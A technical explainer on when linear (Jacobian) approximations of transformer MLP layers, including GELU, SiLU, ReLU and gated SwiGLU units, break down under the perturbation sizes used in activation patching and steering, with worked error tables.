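# How far inputs can move before linear approximations of transformer MLPs break down

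## What a linear approximation of an MLP layer predicts

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by passing a vector for each token position through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. MLP layers are nonlinear, so doubling the change at the input does not generally double the change at the output. Much of the work on interpreting and steering these models still treats an MLP as linear near its current input, and uses only first derivatives to predict how it responds when the input changes. This prediction is nearly exact for small enough changes but becomes useless when they are large enough, and much practical work uses changes of intermediate size.

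### The layer and its input

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. Every attention and MLP layer reads from it and adds its output to it. If x is the vector that reaches an MLP layer and f(x) is the layer's output, the vector that leaves the block is x + f(x).

A plain MLP layer computes

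z = W₁x + b₁,  f(x) = W₂φ(z) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ maps x to a vector z of pre-activations, one for each hidden neuron. There are typically four hidden neurons per residual stream dimension. The activation function φ acts on each pre-activation separately, and W₂ maps the results back to the width of the residual stream. If the graph of φ were a straight line, the whole layer would reduce to one matrix and an offset, and a linear approximation would be exact.

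ReLU, the older choice of φ, is max(0, z), two straight pieces that meet at a corner. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed the smoother GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, replaces Φ with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), giving SiLU(z) = zσ(z). GELU and SiLU are both close to zero for very negative z and close to z for very positive z, and they bend mostly in between.

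Newer models mostly use gated MLPs, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought into the transformer. Without offsets, the formula is

f(x) = W₂(φ(Gx) ⊙ Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit computes an activated gate value from G and a second, purely linear value from V, and outputs their product. With GELU as φ the layer goes by the name GEGLU, and with SiLU, SwiGLU. These two variants gave the lowest perplexity in Shazeer's pre-training comparison, which held the number of parameters fixed; he offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). For linear approximation the product matters, because it curves even when φ does not.

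Most models normalize the residual stream vector before the MLP receives it. The common RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned gain to each entry; layer normalization also subtracts the mean. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis, reasoning that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. This simplification is convenient when the scale stays constant, but a large change to the residual stream also changes the scale. So it matters whether a study changes the stream before normalization or changes the normalized vector, which is x in the two formulas.

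### Jacobian, linear prediction and remainder

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of f at the input x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j moves and the other inputs stay fixed. For any change d to the input,

f(x + d) = f(x) + J(x)d + R(d).

The term J(x)d is the linear prediction of the change in output. The remainder R(d) is the true change minus that prediction. The equation holds for every d by definition, so the accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the size of R(d).

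For a plain MLP, the chain rule gives J(x) = W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁, where diag(φ′(z)) is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current pre-activation. Only these slopes depend on the input, so a linear prediction keeps them fixed at their values at x. If d is added before the normalization, this product is also multiplied on the right by the normalization's derivative.

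The gated layer has two terms, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call the gated and un-gated paths:

J(x)d = W₂[φ′(Gx) ⊙ Vx ⊙ Gd + φ(Gx) ⊙ Vd].

In the gated path, the gate changes with d while the linear value stays fixed, and in the un-gated path, the linear value changes while the gate stays fixed. Both paths omit the effect of the gate and value changing together, as well as the curvature of φ.

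By Taylor's theorem, the remainder of a smooth layer is

R(d) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) H(x + td)[d, d] dt,

where H is the Hessian, the array of second derivatives, and the brackets show that d enters twice, once for each derivative. If H changes little between x and x + d, the integral comes to about ½H(x)[d, d]. Doubling d then multiplies the remainder by four, while the linear prediction only doubles.

Relative error is the length of the remainder divided by the length of the true output change, ‖R(d)‖ / ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖. Write d as a length s times a direction u of length one. For small s,

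relative error ≈ s · ‖H(x)[u, u]‖ / (2‖J(x)u‖),

so the error grows in proportion to the size of the move, at a rate that depends on the direction. (ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, and a plain ReLU layer behaves differently: its remainder is exactly zero until some pre-activation changes sign.)

A gated hidden unit with no activation function, a "bilinear" design that Shazeer also tested, multiplies its gate by its linear value. If both equal one input number x, the output is x², which has a slope of 2 at x = 1. If x then increases by 0.1, the linear approximation predicts a change of 0.2, while the true change is 0.21, a relative error of 4.8%. For an increase of 0.2, the prediction is 0.4 and the true change is 0.44, an error of 9.1%. For an increase of 1, the prediction is 2 and the true change is 3, an error of 33%.

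At x = 0 the same unit has slope zero, so the linear approximation predicts no change and the relative error is 100% however small the move. The proportional rule fails where the first-order response is near zero, because the remainder then makes up most of the response unless d is very small. GELU has such a point near z = −0.75, where it reaches its minimum. The absolute error may be harmless, since a move of 0.01 from zero changes the squared output by only 0.0001. Relative error can also grow without bound as the true change approaches zero. From x = 1, a move of −2 returns the output to its starting value, but the linear approximation predicts a change of −4.

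### How large a change is

Researchers change the input in three main ways. One is a small test perturbation, a step in a random or chosen direction taken to see how the layer responds. The experimenter can make this step as small as they like.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with activations saved from another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), activations saved from "The Louvre is in" overwrite those from "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter measures how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Here d is the saved vector minus the one it replaces, so the two prompts determine its length. If the two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the length of d is √(2 − 2c) times theirs. This factor is 0.45 at a similarity of 0.9 and 1 at 0.5, so even a patch between fairly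 similar activations is a large step.

A steering vector is a fixed direction v that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Often v is the average difference between activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite. The change to the residual stream is d = αv, where α is the steering coefficient. The experimenter chooses α, which has no built-in limit.

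The useful measure for all three is relative size, the length of d divided by the length of the residual stream vector it is added to. This takes some work to recover from steering papers because they conventionally report coefficients in raw activation units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out, although the length of the residual stream grows with model size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives enough detail to see how this growth affects the coefficients. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added unit-length directions to three models and set the range of coefficients for each model by the average length of its residual stream at the steered layer.

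| Model | Average stream length | Largest coefficient in main range | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1577 | 1000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

The coefficients differ by a factor of a hundred, but the relative sizes differ by a factor of only a little over two. A coefficient of 10 is more than a quarter of the stream's average length in the Llama model and well under a hundredth of it in the Qwen model. The length also varies within Qwen, where it was about 1577 over the prompt tokens but only about 840 over the generated tokens, so a coefficient of 1000 has a relative size of 0.63 in the prompt and 1.19 in the generated text.

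Some papers already measure the added vector relative to the length of the residual stream, but they define that length differently. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales all vectors at a layer to a common length and reports the added length divided by the average length of the unsteered stream there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by the current token's own length, so the coefficient equals the relative size at every token. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as the mean activation. This is shorter than the average length of the activations, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Coefficients from these papers are comparable only after division by the same norm. Even then, two changes of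 equal relative size can shift a neuron's pre-activation by very different amounts, depending on how each direction lines up with the neuron's input weights.

### Why anyone wants a linear prediction

Interpretability researchers usually want to know which parts of an MLP's input produced which parts of its output. Running the MLP on a changed input takes little compute, but it gives only the exact output for that one change. The contributions of the parts add in a linear map but not in an MLP, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues restricted most of their analysis to models without MLP layers, partly because they had found these "much harder to get traction on". Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature's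 effect on another through an MLP can mean following an infeasible number of neurons. With a Jacobian, researchers can replace this tracing with one number per pair of features, but only for the input at which they computed it.

Linear approximations are also used because they are fast. One backward pass through a network gives the derivative of an output score with respect to every activation, and attribution patching uses these derivatives to estimate the effects of many patches without running each one. In theoretical work, Adila and colleagues used a first-order formula to compare steering ahead of an MLP with retraining its weights, and found that the two match except for a term from the output matrix.

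Whether such uses are safe depends on the size of the change the derivative is applied to. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the Jacobian of a whole layer, attention and MLP together, and looked for directions that the layer cancels. They applied the Jacobian to everything the previous layer had added to the residual stream. That change is not infinitesimal, so their interpretation depends on the linear prediction holding at that size.

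In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the Jacobian, a local derivative, also predicts the effects of larger changes. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers in the Pythia models. They then subtracted 1 from a single input feature, whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs in one layer, the Jacobian entry nearly matched the size of the change in the output feature. This is good evidence that derivatives can predict the effects of more than tiny changes. But while the change was large for that feature, it was probably modest for the whole input vector, because 32 features were active at once. The Pythia MLPs are also plain ones with GELU, not gated.

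### Layer, network and text

Saying that a model "responds linearly" to an intervention can mean that J(x)d predicts the output of one MLP. It can also mean that a derivative through all the later layers predicts the model's logits, which are its final scores for the next token. People also infer linearity, more loosely, when the steered model still writes sensible text. Any of these can be true when another is false.

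The residual stream carries d past the MLP unchanged, so the block's output changes by d + J(x)d + R(d). If the MLP's output changes by a tenth of the length of d and the linear prediction misses half of that change, the relative error is 50% for the MLP, but the error in the block's output is only 5% of the length of d. Later layers may then shrink or amplify that error. An accurate prediction for the network is therefore weak evidence that the linear approximation of any single MLP is accurate, and accurate approximations of every MLP do not guarantee an accurate prediction for the network.

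*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect of steering on the logits into the added vector αv's direct contribution through the skip connections and a term R(α) for everything else. R(α) is not a Taylor remainder, though the notation can suggest one. It includes the later layers' responses to αv, so it would generally be nonzero even if all those layers were perfectly linear.

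Text quality is even less direct evidence of whether an MLP is in its linear range. If a network's logits were exactly linear in α, the token whose logit rises fastest would eventually win at each position regardless of context, and the output would be nonsense. Broken text therefore doesn't prove that an MLP has left its linear range, and readable text doesn't show that it has stayed there either. Raj had a language model score steered answers for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either the positive or the negative direction. A linear response would have raised the score in one direction and lowered it in the other, so the score did not respond linearly, but the result doesn't show whether the cause lies in the MLPs, attention or the scoring. Whether text counts as sensible also depends on how it is measured. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen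 found settings in which the usual checks for loops and abnormal length flagged no degenerate text, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

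## How far one GELU or SiLU neuron can be pushed

In a plain MLP layer, the activation function is the only source of nonlinearity. When the layer's input changes by d, the pre-activation z of a neuron with input weights w moves by exactly m = w·d, however large d is. Error enters only at the next step, where φ turns z + m into an output. For one neuron, the linear prediction of the change in output is φ′(z)m, the slope at the starting point times the move. (In a gated MLP this describes the activated gate value, before a second moving factor multiplies it.)

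The true change is m times the average slope of φ over the path from z to z + m. It follows that

relative error = |average slope − φ′(z)| / |average slope|.

The linear prediction of a GELU or SiLU neuron's output fails when the neuron's input moves to a part of the activation curve with a different slope, not simply when the input moves far.

### Slope and curvature along the curve

GELU, SiLU and ReLU all have the form zF(z), where F(z) is the probability that a random threshold lies below z, as *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) shows. The threshold follows a standard normal distribution for GELU and a logistic one for SiLU, and for ReLU it is always zero. For the two smooth functions, the product rule gives

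slope = F(z) + zF′(z),  curvature = 2F′(z) + zF″(z),

where curvature means the second derivative. Let p(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) be the standard normal density, which most papers write as φ(z). For GELU, F′ = p and F″ = −zp, so

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zp(z),  GELU″(z) = p(z)(2 − z²).

For SiLU, F′ = σ′ and F″ = σ′(1 − 2σ), so

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + zσ′(z),  SiLU″(z) = σ′(z)(2 + z(1 − 2σ(z))).

Curvature is greatest at z = 0, where it equals twice the density of the threshold, or 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives the maximum for GELU, and *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives it for SiLU. GELU's curvature changes sign at ±√2 and SiLU's at about ±2.40, so their slopes reach their extremes there. GELU's slope ranges from −0.129 to 1.129, and SiLU's from −0.100 to 1.100.

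| z | GELU slope | GELU curvature | SiLU slope | SiLU curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.088 | −0.032 |
| −2 | −0.085 | −0.108 | −0.091 | 0.050 |
| −1 | −0.083 | 0.242 | 0.072 | 0.302 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.242 | 0.928 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 1.085 | −0.108 | 1.091 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1.012 | −0.031 | 1.088 | −0.032 |

For both functions, the slopes at z and −z add up to 1, a symmetry that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses to find GELU's steepest point. GELU's slope is 0 at z = −0.75, so it must be 1 at z = 0.75, which means it rises from 0 to 1 within 1.5 units. SiLU's slope takes about 2.6 units to make the same rise, from z = −1.28 to z = 1.28. Outside these ranges both functions are nearly straight, with a slope near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right.

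Most neurons in a trained model have negative inputs to their activation function. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Channels*, plotted SiLU inputs in several layers of LLaMA-2 and found about 70% of them negative. Strongly active neurons have large positive inputs, and for these Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat a gated unit as approximately bilinear, as if the activation function left the gate unchanged.

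That shortcut works better for single neurons with large gate values than for whole layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full vector of gate pre-activations with its SiLU output at the first token of random sequences, where some layers produce extremely large values. If SiLU acted as the identity, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Large negative inputs, where SiLU is nearly straight with a slope near zero, would also give low values, so the Qwen result does not show that its neurons are on a curved part of SiLU.

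### Moves from zero

GELU and SiLU are both most curved at z = 0. Both have a slope of 0.5 there, so their linear predictions are the same. The second-order prediction adds half the curvature times m², which is 0.399m² for GELU and 0.25m² for SiLU.

| Move | Linear prediction (both) | GELU, true change | GELU, second-order | SiLU, true change | SiLU, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.311 | 0.313 |
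| 1 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.899 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.954 | 2.596 | 1.762 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 1.500 | 2.996 | 5.090 | 2.858 | 3.750 |

The relative errors are:

| Move | GELU, linear | GELU, second-order | SiLU, linear | SiLU, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 41% | 6.8% | 32% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 48% | 31% |

For a move of half a unit from zero, the linear prediction already misses more than a quarter of GELU's response. Adding the second-order term removes nearly all of this error at 0.5 and most of it at 1. For GELU, the term still helps a little at 2 but increases the error at 3. It starts to do more harm than good at a move of about 2.5 for GELU and 3.8 for SiLU. The correction fails because it applies the curvature at zero, the largest anywhere on the curve, to the whole path, while the real curvature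 shrinks and then turns negative.

The third derivative measures how fast the curvature changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which studies second-order corrections for whole networks, gives its largest absolute value as 0.779 for GELU and 0.308 for SiLU. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the second-order approximation is therefore at most 0.130|m|³ for GELU and 0.051|m|³ for SiLU, from any starting point. For a move of 1 from zero, the bound is about 2.3 times the actual error for GELU and 2.7 times for SiLU.

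SiLU does better throughout the table because it bends more gradually. A common approximation to GELU, listed in *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), is zσ(1.702z), which is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.702 in both directions. A GELU neuron moved by 1 from zero should then have about the same relative error as a SiLU neuron moved by 1.7, and both errors are about 41%. Training can scale up a neuron's input weights, which lengthens every move, so SiLU models are not necessarily more linear than GELU models.

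Moves in the opposite direction have the same absolute error but a much larger relative error. When m = −1, a GELU neuron's output falls by 0.159, while the linear prediction is a fall of 0.5. The error is 0.341, the same as for m = +1, but it is now more than twice the true change.

### A neuron that switches on

Suppose a GELU neuron sits at z = −3, where its output is −0.004, and an intervention moves it up by 4, to z = 1. Its output rises by 0.845. The linear prediction is −0.048, which is far too small and has the wrong sign. Each added Taylor term makes the prediction worse, giving −0.296 at second order, −1.01 at third and −2.05 at fourth. SiLU behaves similarly. For the same move, the true change is 0.873, the linear prediction is −0.352 and the second-order prediction is −0.611.

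As a GELU neuron's input rises from z = −3, its output first falls, reaching a minimum of −0.170 at z = −0.75, and then rises. The linear approximation at −3 therefore predicts the correct sign for the change in output until z is nearly zero, but at the minimum the predicted change is about six times too small.

Derivatives at z = −3 describe the curve near −3, where it is almost flat. A different smooth function could match GELU everywhere below −2 and then stay near zero. It would have the same derivatives at −3, but the neuron would never switch on. In practice, the first few derivatives therefore hold almost no information about what happens past the threshold. They also shrink very quickly as z moves further below the threshold, because GELU's slope falls off roughly as |z|e^(−z²/2). At z = −5 the slope is about −0.000007, but increasing z by 6 still raises the output by 0.84.

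Attribution researchers call this problem saturation. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an output rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. A method that relies on the slope at 1 therefore gives the input almost no importance.

The problem matters most for neurons that are usually off and sometimes strongly on. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports this pattern in neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models, whose pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive. If such a neuron detects one specific feature, a patch that introduces the feature will switch it on, but the slope before the patch is almost no help in predicting this.

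In *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA*, Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the size of SiLU's slope, averaged over tokens, to choose which gate neurons to concentrate on in fine-tuning. This makes sense because training moves neurons a little at a time, and slope is a better guide to small updates. The same measure would be misleading as a forecast of how a neuron responds to a patch, since a neuron at z = −1.28, where SiLU's slope is zero, would get the lowest possible score however large the patch.

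Errors on the negative side can matter even though outputs there are small. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, set negative pre-activations to zero in the few neurons of each layer whose pre-activation distributions were furthest from a normal curve. This changes a SiLU output by at most 0.278. Doing it to 2% of the neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doing it to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

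For a single known intervention, z and m are both available exactly, so a researcher who does not need the additivity of a linear map can compute φ(z + m) directly, without a derivative.

### Very long moves

GELU and SiLU both approach the line y = 0 on the left and the line y = z on the right. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that GELU's distance from zero at a negative input z is smaller than the standard normal density p(z), which is below 0.005 at z = −3. By symmetry, GELU is just as close to y = z at the corresponding positive input. ReLU equals 0 for negative inputs and z for positive ones. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.170, and SiLU by at most about 0.278.

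After a long upward move, the true change is therefore about m plus a constant, while the linear prediction is φ′(z)m. The error grows in proportion to m, and the relative error levels off at |1 − φ′(z)|. For GELU this is 50% from z = 0, 101% from z = −3 and only 1% from z = 3. After a long downward move, the output settles near zero while the prediction keeps changing. The relative error then has no upper limit, but the absolute error grows only linearly.

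Two limits on the error hold from any starting point. GELU's curvature never exceeds 0.798, so the error for a move of m is at most 0.399m². Its slope stays between −0.129 and 1.129, so the error is also at most 1.26|m|. The quadratic limit is tighter for moves up to about 3.2, and the linear limit is tighter beyond that. For SiLU, the limits are 0.25m² and 1.20|m|, and they cross at a move of about 4.8.

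Over large input changes, a second-order prediction can be less accurate than a linear one. When a GELU neuron's input moves from 0 to 10, its output increases by 10, while the linear prediction is an increase of 5 and the second-order prediction is an increase of 44.9.

Linear growth does not depend on the exact formulas for GELU and SiLU, since *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) proves that a function approaches a straight line on each side whenever its curvature fades fast enough. The line on the right need not have slope one. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests a gate called MemGLU, which peaks at z ≈ 0.88 and then falls back to zero. Its training curves closely matched SwiGLU's. A linear prediction made on the rising part of that gate would fail for long moves in either direction.

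### ReLU

For a ReLU neuron, the linear prediction is exact until the pre-activation crosses zero, and then the error equals the distance past zero. A move of 4 from z = −3 changes the output by 1, but the predicted change is 0, so the error is 1. The GELU neuron that made the same move had an error of 0.893, so GELU's smoothness makes little difference for a crossing this long.

The choice between ReLU and GELU matters more for short moves. From z = 2, a move of −1 gives a linear prediction that is exact for ReLU and off by 2.5% for GELU. From z = 0.1, a move of −0.5 crosses ReLU's corner at zero, and the relative error is 400% for ReLU and 51% for GELU.

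*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) connects GELU and ReLU through the function zΦ(βz), which is GELU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its curvature is large only within about 1/β of zero and integrates to 1 for every β, because the slope rises from 0 to 1. This curvature is spread over one or two units in GELU and concentrated at zero in ReLU.

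As a result, a ReLU neuron's derivatives don't show how close it is to the corner. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the slope and all higher derivatives are zero, so a second-order correction would add nothing, but moving x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. The pre-activation does predict the failure, because its distance from zero is exactly how far it can move towards the corner before the linear approximation has any error.

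### A rule for the safe move

For a smooth activation function, let C be the largest size of the curvature anywhere between z and z + m. The error is then at most ½Cm², and the true change is at least |φ′(z)m| − ½Cm². Dividing one by the other shows that the relative error stays at or below a chosen level ε if

|m| ≤ 2ε|φ′(z)| / ((1 + ε)C).

The overall maxima, 0.798 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, always work as C. From z = 0, the rule allows a move of 0.11 for GELU and 0.18 for SiLU at 10% error, and 0.25 and 0.40 at 25%. The 10% limits are almost exact for downward moves, but upward moves could be slightly longer, up to 0.14 for GELU and 0.22 for SiLU.

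The rule allows almost no movement where the slope is near zero, as at the bottom of the dip. It is also strict for inactive neurons. At z = −3, a GELU neuron can move up by only about 0.06 before the 10% guarantee no longer holds, even with C taken from the path. In such cases an absolute error limit is usually more useful, and ½Cm² gives one directly.

C must cover the whole path because the curvature at z alone can miss large errors. Using only the curvature at z amounts to comparing the second-order term with the first-order one. GELU's curvature is zero at z = √2, so this comparison would put no limit on the length of a move from there, yet a move of −2 has a relative error of 54%.

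The rule is much too cautious for active neurons, and a simpler one works better. Above z = 0.75, GELU's slope lies between 1 and 1.129. If a neuron starts and ends above 0.75, its starting slope and its average slope over the move are both in this range, so the relative error cannot exceed 13%, however long the move. For SiLU, the threshold is 1.28 and the limit is 10%. A neuron at z = 10 can therefore move by 8 in either direction with little error, whereas the error for a neuron at z = 0 exceeds 10% after a small fraction of a unit.

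Both rules apply to the output of one neuron, not to a model's final scores. Zhang and Wang found a correlation of only 0.04 between the curvature of individual neurons and the curvature of the whole network's response to them.

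## How errors combine across a whole MLP layer

An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons, so its linear prediction error is the same weighted sum of the neurons' errors. Large errors in individual neurons can cancel, leaving the layer close to linear, or add up when many neurons respond to the same direction in the same way.

### The second-order term of a plain layer

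Let mᵢ be the change in neuron i's pre-activation and oᵢ its output weights, which form column i of W₂. To second order, the change in the layer's output is

Σᵢ oᵢφ′(zᵢ)mᵢ + Σᵢ oᵢ · ½φ″(zᵢ)mᵢ².

The first sum is the linear prediction. The second is the leading part of the remainder, where each neuron contributes its output weights times half its curvature times the squared change in its pre-activation. No term mixes two neurons, because the activation function acts on each pre-activation separately.

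Reversing d flips the sign of every linear contribution but leaves the second-order contributions unchanged, because they depend on the square of each neuron's move. The signs of the second-order contributions depend only on the output weights and the curvature. GELU's curvature is positive between −1.41 and 1.41, so cancellation has to come mostly from the output weights. If N neurons make similar moves, the length of the second-order sum grows like √N when their output weights point in unrelated directions, and like N when the weights share a direction. For 10,000 neurons, these differ by a factor of 100.

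The linear approximation errors of two neurons can cancel exactly or add up. Both GELU and SiLU satisfy φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, so a pair of neurons with opposite input weights, biases and output weights is perfectly linear, although each neuron alone is curved. If the output weights are equal instead, the pair computes φ(z) + φ(−z). At z = 0, the slopes of the two terms cancel and their curvatures add, so the linear approximation predicts no change and has a relative error of 100% for any change in z.

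Alignment between the two weight matrices can thus increase the linear response without increasing the curvature as much. *TWEO* (2025) examines an MLP of the form B·GELU(Ax) with an extreme output of 880, and traces that value to a row of B that aligns with one of A's main output patterns. An input along the matching direction changes the inputs to many neurons at once, and the row of B gives each neuron a weight with the same sign as its change, so all the linear contributions add. The second-order contributions multiply the same weights by squared changes, which are never negative, so they add only if most of the neurons change in the same direction.

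### Random and feature directions

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to every neuron's input weights. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity is 1/64, so a step along a random direction changes every neuron's pre-activation slightly. A feature direction, which represents something the model uses, lines up with the input weights of the neurons that respond to that feature, so a step of the same size changes their pre-activations much more.

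Suppose a layer has 16,384 GELU neurons, all at z = 0, with input and output weights of length 1. The table compares the effects of three input changes of length 1. For the feature directions, the input weights of 16 neurons have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the change, and the rest align with it only as much as they would with a random direction.

| Input change | Length of linear term | Length of second-order term | Ratio | Input length at which the ratio is 10% |
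|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 1.0 | 0.022 | 2.2% | 4.6 |
| Feature direction, unrelated output weights | 1.4 | 0.40 | 28% | 0.35 |
| Feature direction, 16 neurons share output weights | 4.1 | 1.6 | 39% | 0.26 |

The linear range is 13 to 18 times longer in the random direction than in the feature directions. Most of the difference arises because the feature directions concentrate the change in 16 aligned neurons. Each of these moves 32 times as far as a typical neuron does under the random change, so its second-order contribution is about 1,000 times larger. Shared output weights multiply the absolute error by four, but they also multiply the linear response by almost three, so they shorten the range only a little further.

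In practice, the errors for a random direction never cancel completely. The squared moves are all positive, so if the output weights of many neurons share a component, that component remains in the sum.

Khemais provides some evidence of how far real curvature falls below the worst case. He derived an upper limit on the second derivative of a SwiGLU MLP combined with the normalization before it, using the largest stretch each weight matrix can produce. He then sampled the curvature at 1,200 combinations of an input and a pair of random directions, in five small transformers trained on a synthetic task. The limit was 650 to 2,400 times the largest sampled curvature. Some of this gap arises because random directions can miss the largest curvature, and some because the limit multiplies worst cases that may never occur together. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a feature direction,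 so these results do not show that curvature is small in the directions researchers patch or steer.

### A gated unit

A gated hidden unit outputs φ(a)b, where a is its gate pre-activation and b its linear value. An input change d moves them by Δa and Δb, which are d's products with the unit's rows of G and V. The linear prediction, the sum of the gated and un-gated paths, is

φ′(a)b·Δa + φ(a)·Δb.

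The second-order terms are

½φ″(a)b·Δa² + φ′(a)·Δa·Δb.

The second-order error of a gated unit has two terms. One is the curvature of the gate, scaled by the value b, and the other is a cross term that comes from the gate and value changing together. There is no Δb² term because the output is linear in b when the gate stays fixed. Multiplying each unit's two terms by its output weights and summing over the layer gives the leading part of the remainder that Adila and colleagues left unexpanded in their first-order formula.

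Raising a and b from 1 to 2 in a SwiGLU unit increases the output from SiLU(1) × 1 = 0.731 to SiLU(2) × 2 = 3.523, a change of 2.792.

| Part of the change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Linear, from the gate | 0.928 |
| Linear, from the value | 0.731 |
| Cross term | 0.928 |
| Gate curvature | 0.151 |
| Third order and above | 0.055 |
| Total | 2.792 |

The linear prediction is 1.659, which misses 41% of the change. The cross term accounts for 82% of the missing amount and the gate's curvature for 13%. If the gate alone rises by 1, the relative error is only 10%, and if the value alone rises by 1, the prediction is exact. A Jacobian can therefore predict the effects of two separate changes well but have a large error when both happen together.

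The cross term can also make the output move in the opposite direction from the linear prediction. If the gate rises by 1 while the value falls from 1 to 0, the output drops by 0.731, whereas the linear prediction is a rise of 0.197.

The gate's curvature can cause more of the error than the product does. A large value b magnifies that curvature, which matters most when the gate input a is near zero. With a = 0, b = 5 and both raised by 1, the gate's curvature contributes 1.25 and the cross term only 0.5. The true change is 4.386 and the linear prediction is 2.5, so the relative error is 43%, about the same as in the previous example, but here it comes mostly from the gate's curvature.

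### Growth under a large push

During a long upward push, a plain GELU or SiLU neuron's output grows in proportion to the push. An open gated unit's output grows with the square of the push, because the unit multiplies two quantities that both grow in proportion to it. The next table continues the example from a = b = 1. Its last column gives the relative error for a plain SiLU neuron that starts at 1 and makes the same move.

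| Rise in a and b | True change | Linear prediction | Linear error | Second-order error | Plain SiLU neuron, linear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 6% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.108 | 0.829 | 25% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.792 | 1.659 | 41% | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 14.98 | 4.98 | 67% | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 120.3 | 16.6 | 86% | 3% | 10% |

As the push gets longer, the linear prediction's error stays near 10% for the plain neuron but approaches 100% for the gated unit. The gated unit's true change grows with the square of the push, while the linear prediction grows only in proportion to it. The second-order prediction remains good because an open gated unit is almost quadratic.

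This accuracy depends on the gate starting open. From a = −3 and b = 1, raising the gate by 4 and the value by 1 increases the output by 1.60. The linear prediction is −0.49 and the second-order prediction is −1.11, so both have the wrong sign, as they did for the plain neuron that switched on. The growth also occurs only when the push raises the gate. If a push drives the gate far negative, SiLU approaches zero faster than the value can grow, so the output also approaches zero.

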